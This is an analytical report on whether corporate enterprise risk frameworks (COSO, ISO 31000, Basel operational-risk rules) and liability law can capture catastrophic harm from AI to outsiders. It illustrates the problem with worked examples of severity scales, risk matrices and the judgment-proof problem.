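# Enterprise Risk Frameworks and Harm to Society: Can a Company's Risk System Represent AI Catastrophe?

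## How companies define and record risk

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, rating, treating and reporting whatever could affect the company's objectives. Without it, a company tends to leave each kind of risk to a different person, such as interest rates to the treasurer and lawsuits to the lawyers, and nobody assesses the risks together. ERM puts them all on one list, rates them by one method and reports the result to the board. One of the best-known guides comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO published its first ERM framework in 2004. The current version, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), describes ERM as habits and practices that are part of strategy and daily work, and states explicitly that it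 is not a department or a checklist.

AI developers are companies too, with boards and objectives, but the worst harms that people fear from AI would fall mostly on outsiders. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, urges developers to borrow techniques from ERM but acknowledges that most risk techniques were developed to protect one particular entity, such as a person or a company. Whether a company's risk system can represent a harm that the company would mostly not bear depends on what the system records.

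### One risk through the cycle

*Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a paper that COSO commissioned from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, describes the steps a company follows to assess its risks. The company first draws up a broad list of risks and sorts them into financial, operational, strategic and compliance categories. At a hypothetical chemical manufacturer with an aging storage tank beside a river, the plant manager would report the tank, and the company would list "tank failure" as an operational risk. The company keeps the list in a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Each row typically holds a description, the name of the manager responsible for the risk, the ratings, the chosen response and the date of the next review.

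Most companies then rate the risk's likelihood and impact, and some also rate how vulnerable they are to the event and how quickly it would unfold. On Curtis and Carey's illustrative likelihood scale, a chance below 10% over the life of an asset is "rare" and a chance of 90% or more is "almost certain". The engineers put the tank's chance of failing at 10%, which makes it "unlikely", a 2 out of 5. Impact is "the extent to which a risk event might affect the enterprise", and companies score it using a table of consequences (money, press coverage, injuries and so on), usually also from 1 to 5.

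A company may rate the same risk twice, first as inherent risk, before management does anything about it, and then as residual risk, after management has responded. Curtis and Carey report that companies apply these terms differently. Some rate inherent risk by assuming that their existing controls fail, while others assume that existing controls work but further ones are not yet in place.

The four standard responses to a risk are to accept it, reduce it, share it or avoid it. For the tank, accepting means leaving it alone, reducing means building a new one, sharing means buying insurance, and avoiding means no longer storing the chemical. Comparing costs and benefits helps the company choose. Suppose a leak would cost $10 million in clean-up, repairs and fines, and a new tank costs $5 million. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the cost of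 a new tank, so the company keeps the old one.

Managers compare ratings across the whole company and report the largest risks to the board, often on a heat map, a grid that plots likelihood against impact. The board may never hear about a single hazard such as one old tank. Under COSO, the board is responsible for reviewing and challenging management's proposed strategy and its risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the board is willing to take in pursuit of the company's objectives. The board also questions management's response when the company's overall risk changes.

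Companies commonly divide responsibility for managing risk according to the three lines model. Business units own the risks and run the controls, a risk function sets the method and challenges the ratings, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board.

*From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a COSO paper that draws on a survey and interviews with practitioners, argues that risk registers and heat maps often take a great deal of effort without affecting any decision. It opens with a fictional director who has half an hour before a meeting to read a packet containing a heat map, 25 top risks and a paragraph on risk appetite, and who cannot tell what anyone wants her to decide. COSO has little reason to criticize how its own framework is used, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. This is a second obstacle for catastrophic risk, since a company can list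 a danger in its register without changing what it does.

### Three definitions of risk

COSO's 2017 framework defines risk as "the possibility that events will occur and affect the achievement of ...". *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), guidance on environmental, social and governance risks by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), repeats this definition. The effects can be good or bad, and the examples of bad ones are missed revenue targets and a damaged reputation. An event that kills people outside the company is therefore a risk only to the extent that it hinders the company's own objectives.

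The 2018 guidance includes a timeline of "organizations that have experienced ESG-related impacts". One entry is the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 workers. More than 25 brands used the factory. The guidance mentions the deaths, but it lists the collapse as an impact on organizations.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the other general-purpose guide, ISO 31000. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, for better or worse. This wording is looser than COSO's and doesn't specify whose objectives are meant, but the standard's scope is limited to "risk faced by organizations". ISO counts anyone whom a decision can affect as a stakeholder, and it treats interaction with stakeholders as part of managing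 risk. But it defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives, so an injury to a stakeholder counts as a consequence only if it affects the organization's objectives. With ordinary commercial objectives, ISO's definition counts the same loss as COSO's, though it allows a company to adopt wider objectives.

A third edition is due to replace that text. ISO's *Risk management* page for the new edition shows a committee draft under review. ISO also lists a group on "societal risk management" under the same technical committee.

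Banks use a narrower notion of risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the amount on which capital requirements are based.) The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. According to a footnote, legal risk covers fines, penalties and punitive damages resulting from supervisors' actions, as well as private settlements.

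The definition covers only the bank's own losses, and not all of those. If customers leave after a scandal, the bank loses money, but the definition excludes that loss because it is reputational damage.

### What a bank enters when its error hurts outsiders

The Basel rules are useful because they are detailed enough to cover bookkeeping. Suppose a bank's software wrongly labels several thousand people as fraudsters, many of whom were never its customers, and passes their names to other lenders. These people lose mortgages, businesses and jobs, and the damage comes to €100 million. Some of them sue, and the bank settles for €10 million and pays its lawyers €2 million. Its insurer later reimburses €4 million.

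The bank enters €8 million. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision rules require it to count settlements and other direct charges to its accounts, write-downs, legal and advisory costs tied to the event, repair costs, and provisions. It then subtracts recoveries from insurers and others, but only once it has received the money. It excludes insurance premiums and anything it spends afterwards on better systems.

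An entry requires a loss to the bank of at least €20,000, so an error that ruins somebody who never sues may leave no entry. The bank must record a legal loss no later than when it sets up a reserve for what it will probably have to pay, which can be years after the harm. It must also record dates, recoveries and some description of the causes, but the rules do not require it to record what the victims lost.

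This figure can then affect how much capital the bank must hold. A bank above a certain size calculates its Loss Component by multiplying its average annual losses over ten years by 15, so one €8 million entry raises the average by €0.8 million and the component by €12 million. The higher this component is relative to another that reflects the bank's volume of business, the more capital the bank must hold, though national supervisors may switch this adjustment off. All these numbers would be the same if the victims had lost €1 billion and settled for the same €10 million.

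The committee's list of event types does include injury. One category includes losses from "payment of personal injury claims", and another covers losses that arise from the nature or design of a product. Both count the bank's loss, because the rules are meant to protect banks from payments that could make them insolvent. These figures therefore don't measure the size of the harm.

### Harm the company does not pay for

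Back to the tank. The $10 million was what a leak would cost the manufacturer. Suppose the leak would also do $90 million of damage to fisheries and towns downstream, for which the company would never pay. The $10 million is the firm loss, the part of an event's cost that the company itself bears. The $90 million is externalized harm, the part that falls on others and that the company does not pay for:

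$$\text{total cost} = \text{firm loss} + \text{externalized harm}$$

Counting the total cost reverses the decision. A 10% chance of a $100 million cost is an expected cost of $10 million, twice the $5 million price of a new tank. The company's arithmetic was correct, but it compared the price of the tank with only the $1 million of expected damage it would bear itself, leaving out the $9 million that would fall on others.

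Economists call such an uncompensated side effect an externality. In the 1920s, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing the activity by the amount of the uncompensated harm, so that the company would count the missing $90 million among its own costs. Ronald Coase answered in 1960 that if legal rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing, the parties would negotiate the efficient result, whoever held the rights. The towns, for instance, could help pay for the new tank and still be better off, but they would first have to know about the tank and agree on who pays.

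Second parties, such as customers, investors and suppliers, deal with the company and can take their business elsewhere. Third parties, such as the people downstream, don't have that option because they have no dealings with the company. AI Frontiers classes the gravest AI risks as risks to third parties. Its example is a terrorist who develops a bioweapon with the help of an AI system, in which case society at large bears the harm rather than the system's developer.

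### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Adding up the costs of a risk leaves out who chose to run it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts the people whom a risk concerns into three roles: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can hold several roles, and a mountaineer climbing alone holds all three. The analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, then weighs risk against benefit for each individual and examines how both are distributed. A large total benefit therefore does not by itself justify a risk if the people who benefit are different from the people who might die.

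Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the three roles to AI. They argue that people who can be harmed by an AI system but have no say over it depend on those who do have a say. They use "domination", a term from political theory, for what this relationship can become when the decision-makers neglect their responsibilities.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer is about to release a model that will bring in $3 billion of revenue. The release also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody will use the model to make a pathogen that kills 100,000 people, none of whom ever used the product.

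The developer's executives and board decide. The company, its investors and its staff gain, and so do the paying users, who get a tool they want. Exposure is far wider. The executives and the users are exposed as well, since a pathogen does not check for subscriptions, but they hold other roles besides. The people who never used the product are exposed and nothing else. (Some of them might gain indirectly, say from a medicine that a user of the model helps to discover. Nobody asked them whether that was worth it.)

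The release is expected to cause ten deaths on average. The developer can add "misuse of the model" to its risk register, name an owner and rate the likelihood as "rare". Under COSO's definition, it would assess the impact by how 100,000 deaths would affect its strategy and business objectives. A loss table modelled on Basel's would record the fines, settlements and legal fees the developer ended up paying.

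## Severity scales and risk appetite set by company finances

The developer in that example now has to rate "misuse of the model". For this it needs a severity scale, the table that companies use to score impact. Curtis and Carey offer an illustrative one, which looks like this in shortened form:

| Rating | Money | Press and market | Regulators and courts | Injuries | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
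| 5 Extreme | Loss of $X million or more | Lasting bad press abroad, drastic loss of market share | Prosecution, large fines, class actions, jailed leaders | Serious injuries or deaths | Several senior leaders leave |
| 4 Major | Next band down | Lasting bad press nationally, significant loss of market share | Report to a regulator that requires a major corrective project | Some hospital stays | Some senior managers leave |
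| 3 Moderate | Next band down | Brief bad press nationally | Reported breach, corrected at once | Outpatient treatment | Widespread morale problems |
| 2 Minor | Next band down | Local damage to reputation | Reportable incident, no follow-up | None or minor | General morale problems |
| 1 Incidental | Lowest band | Local press attention, soon over | Nothing to report | None | Isolated dissatisfaction |

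On COSO's scale, an event takes the highest rating it gets in any column, so an event that meets one of the criteria for a 5 is rated 5 even if every other column is at 1. The scale therefore measures more than financial loss, and a company using it couldn't rate a fatal accident as minor just because the accident cost little.

Still, four of the five columns describe things that happen to the company. The fifth covers injuries to employees and "third parties, such as customers or vendors". Customers and vendors are second parties in this report's terms. "Such as" could include strangers, but the scale doesn't list them.

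The columns also imply that different harms with the same rating are equally severe. Both a death and the departure of several senior leaders are rated 5. Presumably nobody at Deloitte thinks these are equally bad, but someone reading a register that records only the rating can't tell them apart.

COSO's *Compendium of Examples* (2018), written by the accounting firm PwC, describes a fictional fruit juice company that rates impact against its own objectives when it launches a plant-based line. Its manufacturing team rates poor quality or consistency 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, because customers' needs would go unmet. It rates contamination 3 for both, because the objective at stake is making high-quality juice at the best possible price. The example doesn't specify the contaminant, and the team may have had a harmless one in mind, but the method didn't require them to consider who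 might fall ill.

### Where the money bands come from

Curtis and Carey leave the X in "$X million" blank. They explain in a footnote that companies typically measure financial impact as a gain or loss, or by its effect on earnings or capital. As an invented example, suppose a company starts its top band at 20% of annual earnings, the next at 10%, then 5%, then 1%. If it earns $500 million a year, a loss of $150 million is 30% of earnings and rates a 5. If it earns $5 billion, the same loss is 3% and rates a 2.

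Scaling severity ratings to a company's finances is sensible if the aim is to identify threats to the company's survival. But an accident hurts its victims just as badly whatever the company's finances. And as an AI developer grows, its products reach more people while the same financial loss receives a lower severity rating.

Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* scale has the numbers filled in and uses only three levels. "High" financial impact starts at an annual loss of $10 million. "High" impact on health and safety covers widespread or serious illness or injury, including anything that may result in death. This row is wider than COSO's because it doesn't restrict whose death counts. Another row, for "human capital", measures the share of the university's own employees or students affected and reaches "High" at 25%.

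One of Georgetown's tests for likelihood is whether an event has happened at other institutions. If it has never occurred in higher education, its likelihood on that test is low. This is reasonable for fires and data breaches, which have a long record. But an AI developer that copied the test would rate a pandemic caused by misuse of its model as unlikely because no developer had caused one yet.

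### The score of a rare catastrophe

COSO's scale gives one death and ten thousand deaths the same score of 5. Any scale with a highest level must group together all harms above some threshold, but on this one a single fatal workplace accident is enough to reach it. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) similarly puts an incident leading to death in the same top level as one that affects a large number of patients, according to the criteria reproduced in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015).

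The likelihood scale has the same problem at its low end. Its lowest band is "once in 100 years or less", so an event with a 1-in-200 chance each year and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year both rate a 1, although the first is 500 times as likely. The version for the life of an asset or project is even coarser, because its "rare" band covers any chance below 10%.

Many organizations combine the two ratings by multiplying them:

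$$\text{score} = \text{likelihood rating} \times \text{impact rating}$$

*Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, a paper on workplace safety, describes how the designer of a risk matrix sorts its cells into groups of similar risk by multiplying each cell's row and column numbers. In a five-by-five grid, the products run from 1 to 25.

COSO's scales can rank an accident that would kill ten thousand people far below a regulator's order that would require a major corrective project. If the accident has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, it scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 5. If the company expects the order about once in 10 years, the order scores 4 for likelihood ("likely") and 4 for impact ("major"), which multiply to 16. The accident would kill an average of 50 people a year. If the project costs $20 million, the order would cost an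 average of $2 million a year. Even at $1 million per life, the accident's average annual loss is 25 times as large as the order's.

It ranks level with isolated staff dissatisfaction, which scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact if some occurs every year.

Safety work can also leave the score unchanged. If the company spent heavily on safeguards and cut the chance of the accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, the score would still be 5. A manager who wants to show the board an improvement would do better to spend the money on dealing with the regulator.

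Curtis and Carey warn that the numbers on their scales are labels and not suitable for arithmetic, though they note that some companies multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. They also describe companies that give extra weight to impact. Such a company may rate an extreme impact that is "possible" (5 × 3) as a very high risk, but a moderate impact that is "frequent" (3 × 5) as only high, even though both products are 15. They tell companies to review the ranking afterwards using other considerations, such as impact alone.

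That review could keep a rare catastrophe from being overlooked, if somebody thinks to use it that way. The worked example doesn't show this happening. In it, a company identifies 60 risks, plots them on a heat map and sends the 12 rated "very high" to its executives and board. All 12 have a likelihood of at least 3.3, and they include exchange-rate fluctuations, which have an impact of 2.7.

### When risk matrices misrank risks

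The most influential criticism of risk matrices (grids like the heat map, which assign a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity) is risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox studied their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give identical ratings to hazards of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

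He also found that matrices can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the severe events are the rare ones. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example. Put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}$$

for some constant *z*. Divide each scale into "low" and "high". A risk that is low on both counts as low, and a risk that is high on one of them counts as medium. Now take *z* = 0.75 and put the dividing line at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so it rates "medium", and its true size is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A risk with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40, so it rates "low", and its true size is 0.14. With these numbers every medium risk is smaller than every low one, and a company would do better to toss a coin.

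One might try to solve this by coloring the matrix more carefully. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions for doing so. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small rise in likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red. Cells that cover similar amounts of risk must have the same color, at least for red and green.

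Every cell in the bottom row of the matrix, where likelihood is lowest, includes likelihoods close to zero, and so includes risks close to zero whatever the severity. No cell in that row can be red, because it would then contain risks smaller than some in the green corner, which Cox's conditions forbid. From all three conditions together, Cox proves the stronger result that the whole bottom row must be green and no cell in the row above it can be red.

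A company that follows Cox's rules therefore has to put its rare catastrophes in the lowest category. His proof is correct if severity can't exceed 1, as he assumes, because a tiny likelihood then guarantees a small risk. But the top level of COSO's scale has no maximum. Its rare-and-extreme cell contains both a 1-in-100,000 chance of one death and a 1-in-200 chance of ten thousand deaths. The expected number of deaths is five million times as high for the second risk, so no single color is right for both.

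Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's claim about misranking on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), a condition under which Cox would expect misranking. The researchers used logarithmic bands, in which each level is ten times the one below, and risks in the "low" category still differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked none of the real infections wrongly. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organizations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

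This is only somewhat reassuring, because the twelve infections left much of the matrix empty and the severity ratings were the researchers' own judgments. Consistent coloring also seems to be uncommon. An article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* reports that most of the papers examined had inconsistently colored matrices, in which, for instance, some red cells held less risk than some yellow ones.

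Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, complains instead that Cox simply groups probabilities and leaves out the tables that describe each level in words. Good descriptions help two managers give the same event the same rating. But COSO's scale has such descriptions, and an accident that kills ten thousand people still scores 5.

### Capacity, appetite and tolerance

How a company responds to a risk depends on the risk's rating and on how much risk the company is able and willing to take. Risk capacity is the most risk a company can absorb, and its capital usually sets that limit. Within it, the board sets the company's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to take. Risk tolerance is the level of a particular risk beyond which somebody must act. COSO also uses "tolerance" for acceptable variation in performance.

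Suppose a developer has $20 billion of capital. Its board might be willing to lose up to $2 billion in a bad year, and might require a report on any single risk that could cost more than $200 million. The company would count a catastrophe that did $500 billion of damage as a loss of at most $20 billion, because it has no more to lose.

Risk appetite also affects where the boundaries between risk levels fall on a heat map. Curtis and Carey explain that a company with a larger appetite moves them toward the upper right, where likelihood and impact are highest. A risk can therefore drop from "very high" to "high" because the board has become more willing to take chances, even though the danger to the people exposed to it has not changed.

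Luttenton and colleagues describe the risk appetite statement of a retail brokerage that they interviewed but don't name. The chief risk officer and senior leaders wrote down in plain terms which risks the firm would and wouldn't take. The two limits they mention, that the firm would not trade on its own account or use its balance sheet to borrow heavily, both protect the firm's own money. Any new initiative was tested first against the statement, and those that failed could go to the board. By Luttenton and colleagues' account, the statement affected what the firm did, which is more than most such statements achieve.

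An appetite statement can still put safety ahead of money. PwC's compendium gives an example for Delta, a fictional oil and gas distributor that is considering smart meters. Delta will pursue innovation unless it raises safety concerns or seriously disrupts operations. It will consider innovation that threatens its financial performance "only where customer safety risks are unacceptably high", which means it would accept financial trouble to protect its customers.

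So the concept of appetite doesn't require a company to put profit first. But Delta arrived at its statement by considering four groups (customers, employees, regulators and suppliers), and someone who lives above one of its pipelines but heats with electricity is in none of them. Delta's stated core values mention the communities where it operates, but its wording on safety doesn't.

### What COSO's 2026 guidance changes

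Luttenton and colleagues accept much of the criticism of scoring. They write that multiplying likelihood by impact gives something like an expected loss, while many of a board's decisions depend on extreme outcomes and on how fast conditions can change. They also describe an organizational problem in which nobody wants to own a high-scoring risk, so managers negotiate the score down until the bubble leaves the upper right corner of the heat map, even though the risk is just as large.

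Their diagnosis is only partly right for rare catastrophes. Extreme outcomes do need separate attention, but the company in the example above misranked its risks because it multiplied labels instead of probabilities and losses. Correctly calculating the average (expected) loss would have put the mass-casualty accident well ahead of the regulator's order.

Instead of a score, Luttenton and colleagues recommend a small number of scenarios with a range of outcomes, including at least one bad enough to force a change of plan. The company then picks a few triggers, which are indicators that conditions have changed, and assigns someone to watch each one. For the developer, the bad scenario could be the pathogen, and a trigger could be a test result showing that the model gives more help with dangerous biology than its predecessor did. The board would then read "100,000 deaths" and the date of the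 next test instead of a score of 5.

This is a real improvement, but the basis for comparing risks stays the same. Luttenton and colleagues want companies to compare risks by their range of outcomes, how fast conditions could change and how much the risks could disrupt strategic objectives, so that leaders can focus on those most likely to alter their plans. They also observe that companies often begin setting thresholds where they already measure well. Their examples are credit, liquidity and interest rates, which are very different from harm to outsiders.

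### Would more levels or more rows help?

An obvious objection is that COSO's scale is only an illustration. Curtis and Carey tell companies to adapt their scales to their industry, size, complexity and culture, and many scales already have a row for health and safety. A developer worried about catastrophe could therefore write a better scale.

It could, and more levels would remove both of the effects described above. The developer could add severity levels for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and could split "rare" into steps of ten down to one in a million. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* notes that some designers in aerospace and nuclear power already define their categories by quantities. If every step is a factor of ten, the company should add the ratings rather than multiply them, because

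$$\log_{10}(\text{probability} \times \text{severity}) = \log_{10}(\text{probability}) + \log_{10}(\text{severity})$$

Scales whose labels rise geometrically may also be easier to read. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text, but that geometric labels could help people understand them.

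Adding levels to a scale has drawbacks. Curtis and Carey advise against ten-point scales because people waste time arguing over whether something is a 6 or a 7. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that more levels give finer resolution but can make the result less accurate when data are scarce. This concern applies fully to the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, where a team may be unable to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. It hardly applies to severity. A company can distinguish one death from ten thousand without a dataset, so it has little excuse for giving them the same rating.

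Adding a row to a severity scale can change a risk's rating without changing what the company does about it. Suppose the leak from the chemical tank would also kill 20 people downstream. The manufacturer adds a row for "harm to the public", and the tank's impact goes from, say, a 3 to a 5. The tank moves up the list, and the board may hear about it for the first time. But the company still compares costs and benefits as before, without using the rating. Its own expected loss is still far below the price of a new tank, so it keeps the old one.

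To get a different decision, the company has to change the rule. It could count deaths and downstream damage as costs at full value, or set a limit that no profit can override, as some safety regulators do for the sites they oversee. For example, a developer could refuse to release any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1,000 deaths among outsiders. The release in the running example, with its 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, would fail that test, and the developer would have to give up or postpone $3 billion of revenue. Under COSO's framework, a board is free to set such a limit, and also to raise it the following year without asking the people who would be exposed.

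## How much harm returns to the company through liability, fines and insurance

A limit on deaths requires the board to give up $3 billion to protect people who have no power over it. Defenders of ordinary ERM can answer that the law should protect those people. If courts and regulators make a company pay for all the harm it does, its firm loss equals the harm, and managers who consider only fines and settlements will still decide correctly.

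In the simple case of the chemical tank, if the fisheries and towns downstream could sue and recover their $90 million, the manufacturer's own expected loss would rise from $1 million to $10 million. It would then buy the new tank without anyone needing to rewrite the severity scale.

Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a liable company adds precautions until another dollar spent on safety would prevent only a dollar of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the assumptions: everyone is rational, fully informed and uninsured, there are no other market failures, and the courts work as the law intends. The law doesn't have to specify the precautions, which is an advantage in AI because developers know more about their systems than regulators do.

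The law sometimes comes close to this. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds, over pirated copies of their books. The authors could show which books were theirs, copyright law provides for damages per work, and the company had the money.

The victims of a catastrophe would find it harder to recover their losses. Someone has to discover that the company was involved, prove that its conduct caused the harm and establish that it owed the victims a duty. A court must then award the full loss, and the company must be able to pay it.

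### When a stranger misuses the model

Suppose that somebody does use the model to make the pathogen in the running example, and 100,000 people die.

People would notice the deaths but might never learn that an AI model was involved. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began. Even if the police caught the attacker, much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs, and there might be no logs if the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. The comparison is loose because fraudsters also try to hide the harm itself.

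Next, the families have to prove causation. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose the attacker had a 2% chance of success using textbooks and search engines, and a 3% chance using the model as well. If the attack succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference, so the families lose and collect nothing. Had the model raised the chance from 1% to 3%, the figure would be two in three, and they could collect everything. On average the model is responsible for a third of the deaths in the first case and two-thirds in the second, so the developer pays too little or too much. (Real trials are messier, and a developer could also argue that the attacker would simply have used a rival's model.)

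Courts are also often reluctant to find that one person had a legal duty to guard against another's crime, though they are more willing when the crime was foreseeable. The families would probably have to show, too, that the developer was negligent, meaning that it took less care than it should have. Legislators can block such claims in advance, as the US Congress did in 2005 when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal use of their weapons.

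Damages would also leave out much of the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. In a well-known 2020 estimate of that size by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, nearly half of the total was lost economic output. American courts generally don't compensate a business for a purely financial loss when nobody has injured its owner or damaged its property, so a restaurant that closed because its customers stayed home would get nothing.

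The effects of these gaps multiply. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that anyone traces the harm to the developer, the victims then have a one-in-two chance of winning, and the court counts half of their losses. On average, the developer would pay a twelfth of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

### The judgment-proof problem

No developer has unlimited money. A company is judgment-proof if it is unable to pay the full damages for which it is liable. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed what follows from this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *L* the harm it does and *W* the wealth that the company has at stake. If the law works perfectly in every other respect,

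$$\text{expected social loss} = p \times L$$

$$\text{expected firm loss} = p \times \min(L, W)$$

While the harm, *L*, is smaller than the most the company can pay, *W*, the company bears its full cost. Once *L* exceeds *W*, further harm costs the company nothing, so it has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in the dangerous activity.

Anthropic's stock market listing provides figures for *W*. Its market value at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, was about $1.3 trillion according to The Paypers (2026), or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue. Nobody has measured *p* or *L*, so the table assumes, purely for illustration, a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage.

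| What limits the loss | Amount | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the whole harm) | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Market value, fully diluted | $1.8 trillion | $18 billion |
| Market value, shares outstanding | $1.3 trillion | $13 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $132 billion | $1.3 billion |

On these numbers, the shareholders have 13% as much at stake as society does.

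The last row concerns the victims. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. If victims could collect only that, their expected recovery would be about $1.3 billion a year, against expected harm of $100 billion.

The cap on shareholders' losses is higher than the cap on victims' recovery because most of the $1.3 trillion is what investors will pay today for profits they expect in future. If a catastrophe ends the business, those profits never arrive. Shareholders lose the whole $1.3 trillion (limited liability protects them from losing more), while victims can collect only from what is left, mainly cash, securities and the proceeds from selling equipment and software. The prospect of a fall in the share price can deter the company beforehand, but the fall doesn't compensate anyone.

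The $132 billion could be too low because it predates the share sale, which together with a private placement raised $107.3 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) notes that some of the shares on offer belonged to existing holders, who keep the proceeds. Adding the entire sum anyway would bring the total to $239 billion and the victims' expected recovery to $2.4 billion a year.

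A company that survives can also pay out of later profits. Asbestos claims drove the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982, and the reorganization gave a victims' trust a large block of the company's shares. This works only if the business can continue, and a government might not let a developer keep operating after its model had helped to kill 100,000 people.

But the victims would have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion. Suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts, though probably far less than the full amount. If the disaster caused $10 trillion of harm, their claims would reduce the victims' share only slightly. If it caused $500 billion of harm and suppliers successfully claimed all $895 billion, they would take almost two-thirds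 of the remaining assets.

### Is $1.3 trillion enough to make a company careful?

One might reply that a company worth over a trillion dollars already has a strong reason to avoid catastrophe. The people who run Anthropic have a great deal to lose personally. The Paypers reports that its seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They also hold just over half the votes.

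This is a good but incomplete reply. Anthropic's market value doesn't limit its shareholders' loss from a disaster that does less than $1.3 trillion of damage, though the other gaps in the law remain. But a developer with $20 billion at stake, like the one in the earlier discussion of risk capacity, would have an expected loss of only $200 million a year on the same assumptions.

Shareholders have a financial reason to support a safeguard only if it saves them more than it costs. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, which would be worth $50 billion a year to society and $6.5 billion a year to the shareholders. The shareholders should want the company to buy it at $5 billion a year but refuse it at $20 billion, even though society would still gain a net $30 billion a year at the higher price.

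The reply also fails for precautions that make a catastrophe smaller without preventing it. Suppose a developer could stockpile vaccines or share its data with health authorities, so that an outbreak did $2 trillion of damage instead of $10 trillion. This would be worth $80 billion a year to society but nothing to the shareholders, because they would lose their whole investment in either case.

A high valuation also makes caution expensive. If postponing a model lowered Anthropic's market value by 1%, say because a rival released one first, shareholders would lose $13 billion, as much as they would gain from eliminating the risk of catastrophe for a year. Friedman argues that such races lead developers to cut corners even when all of them would prefer to slow down.

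Shavell found that the choice of legal rule can help. The calculations above assume strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the safeguard that halves the risk costs $10 billion a year. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $13 billion without the safeguard and $16.5 billion with it ($10 billion plus the remaining $6.5 billion of expected loss), so it doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees the company from liability, so it expects to pay $10 billion with the safeguard instead of $13 billion without it, and it buys it.

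A negligence rule can therefore get a judgment-proof company to take proper care if the company has enough to lose and the court knows which precautions to demand. The second condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. The calculation also assumes that shareholders lose money only through liability, but a catastrophe might well destroy the company whether or not it was negligent.

### Evidence from pollution, fines and Bhopal

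Companies seem to take less care when the law shields them from liability for part of the damage they cause. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where appeals courts had held them liable more readily, and changed less elsewhere. After the ruling, toxic emissions from the plants of subsidiaries with newly protected parents rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other subsidiaries, apparently because the first group invested less in pollution control and not because it produced more.

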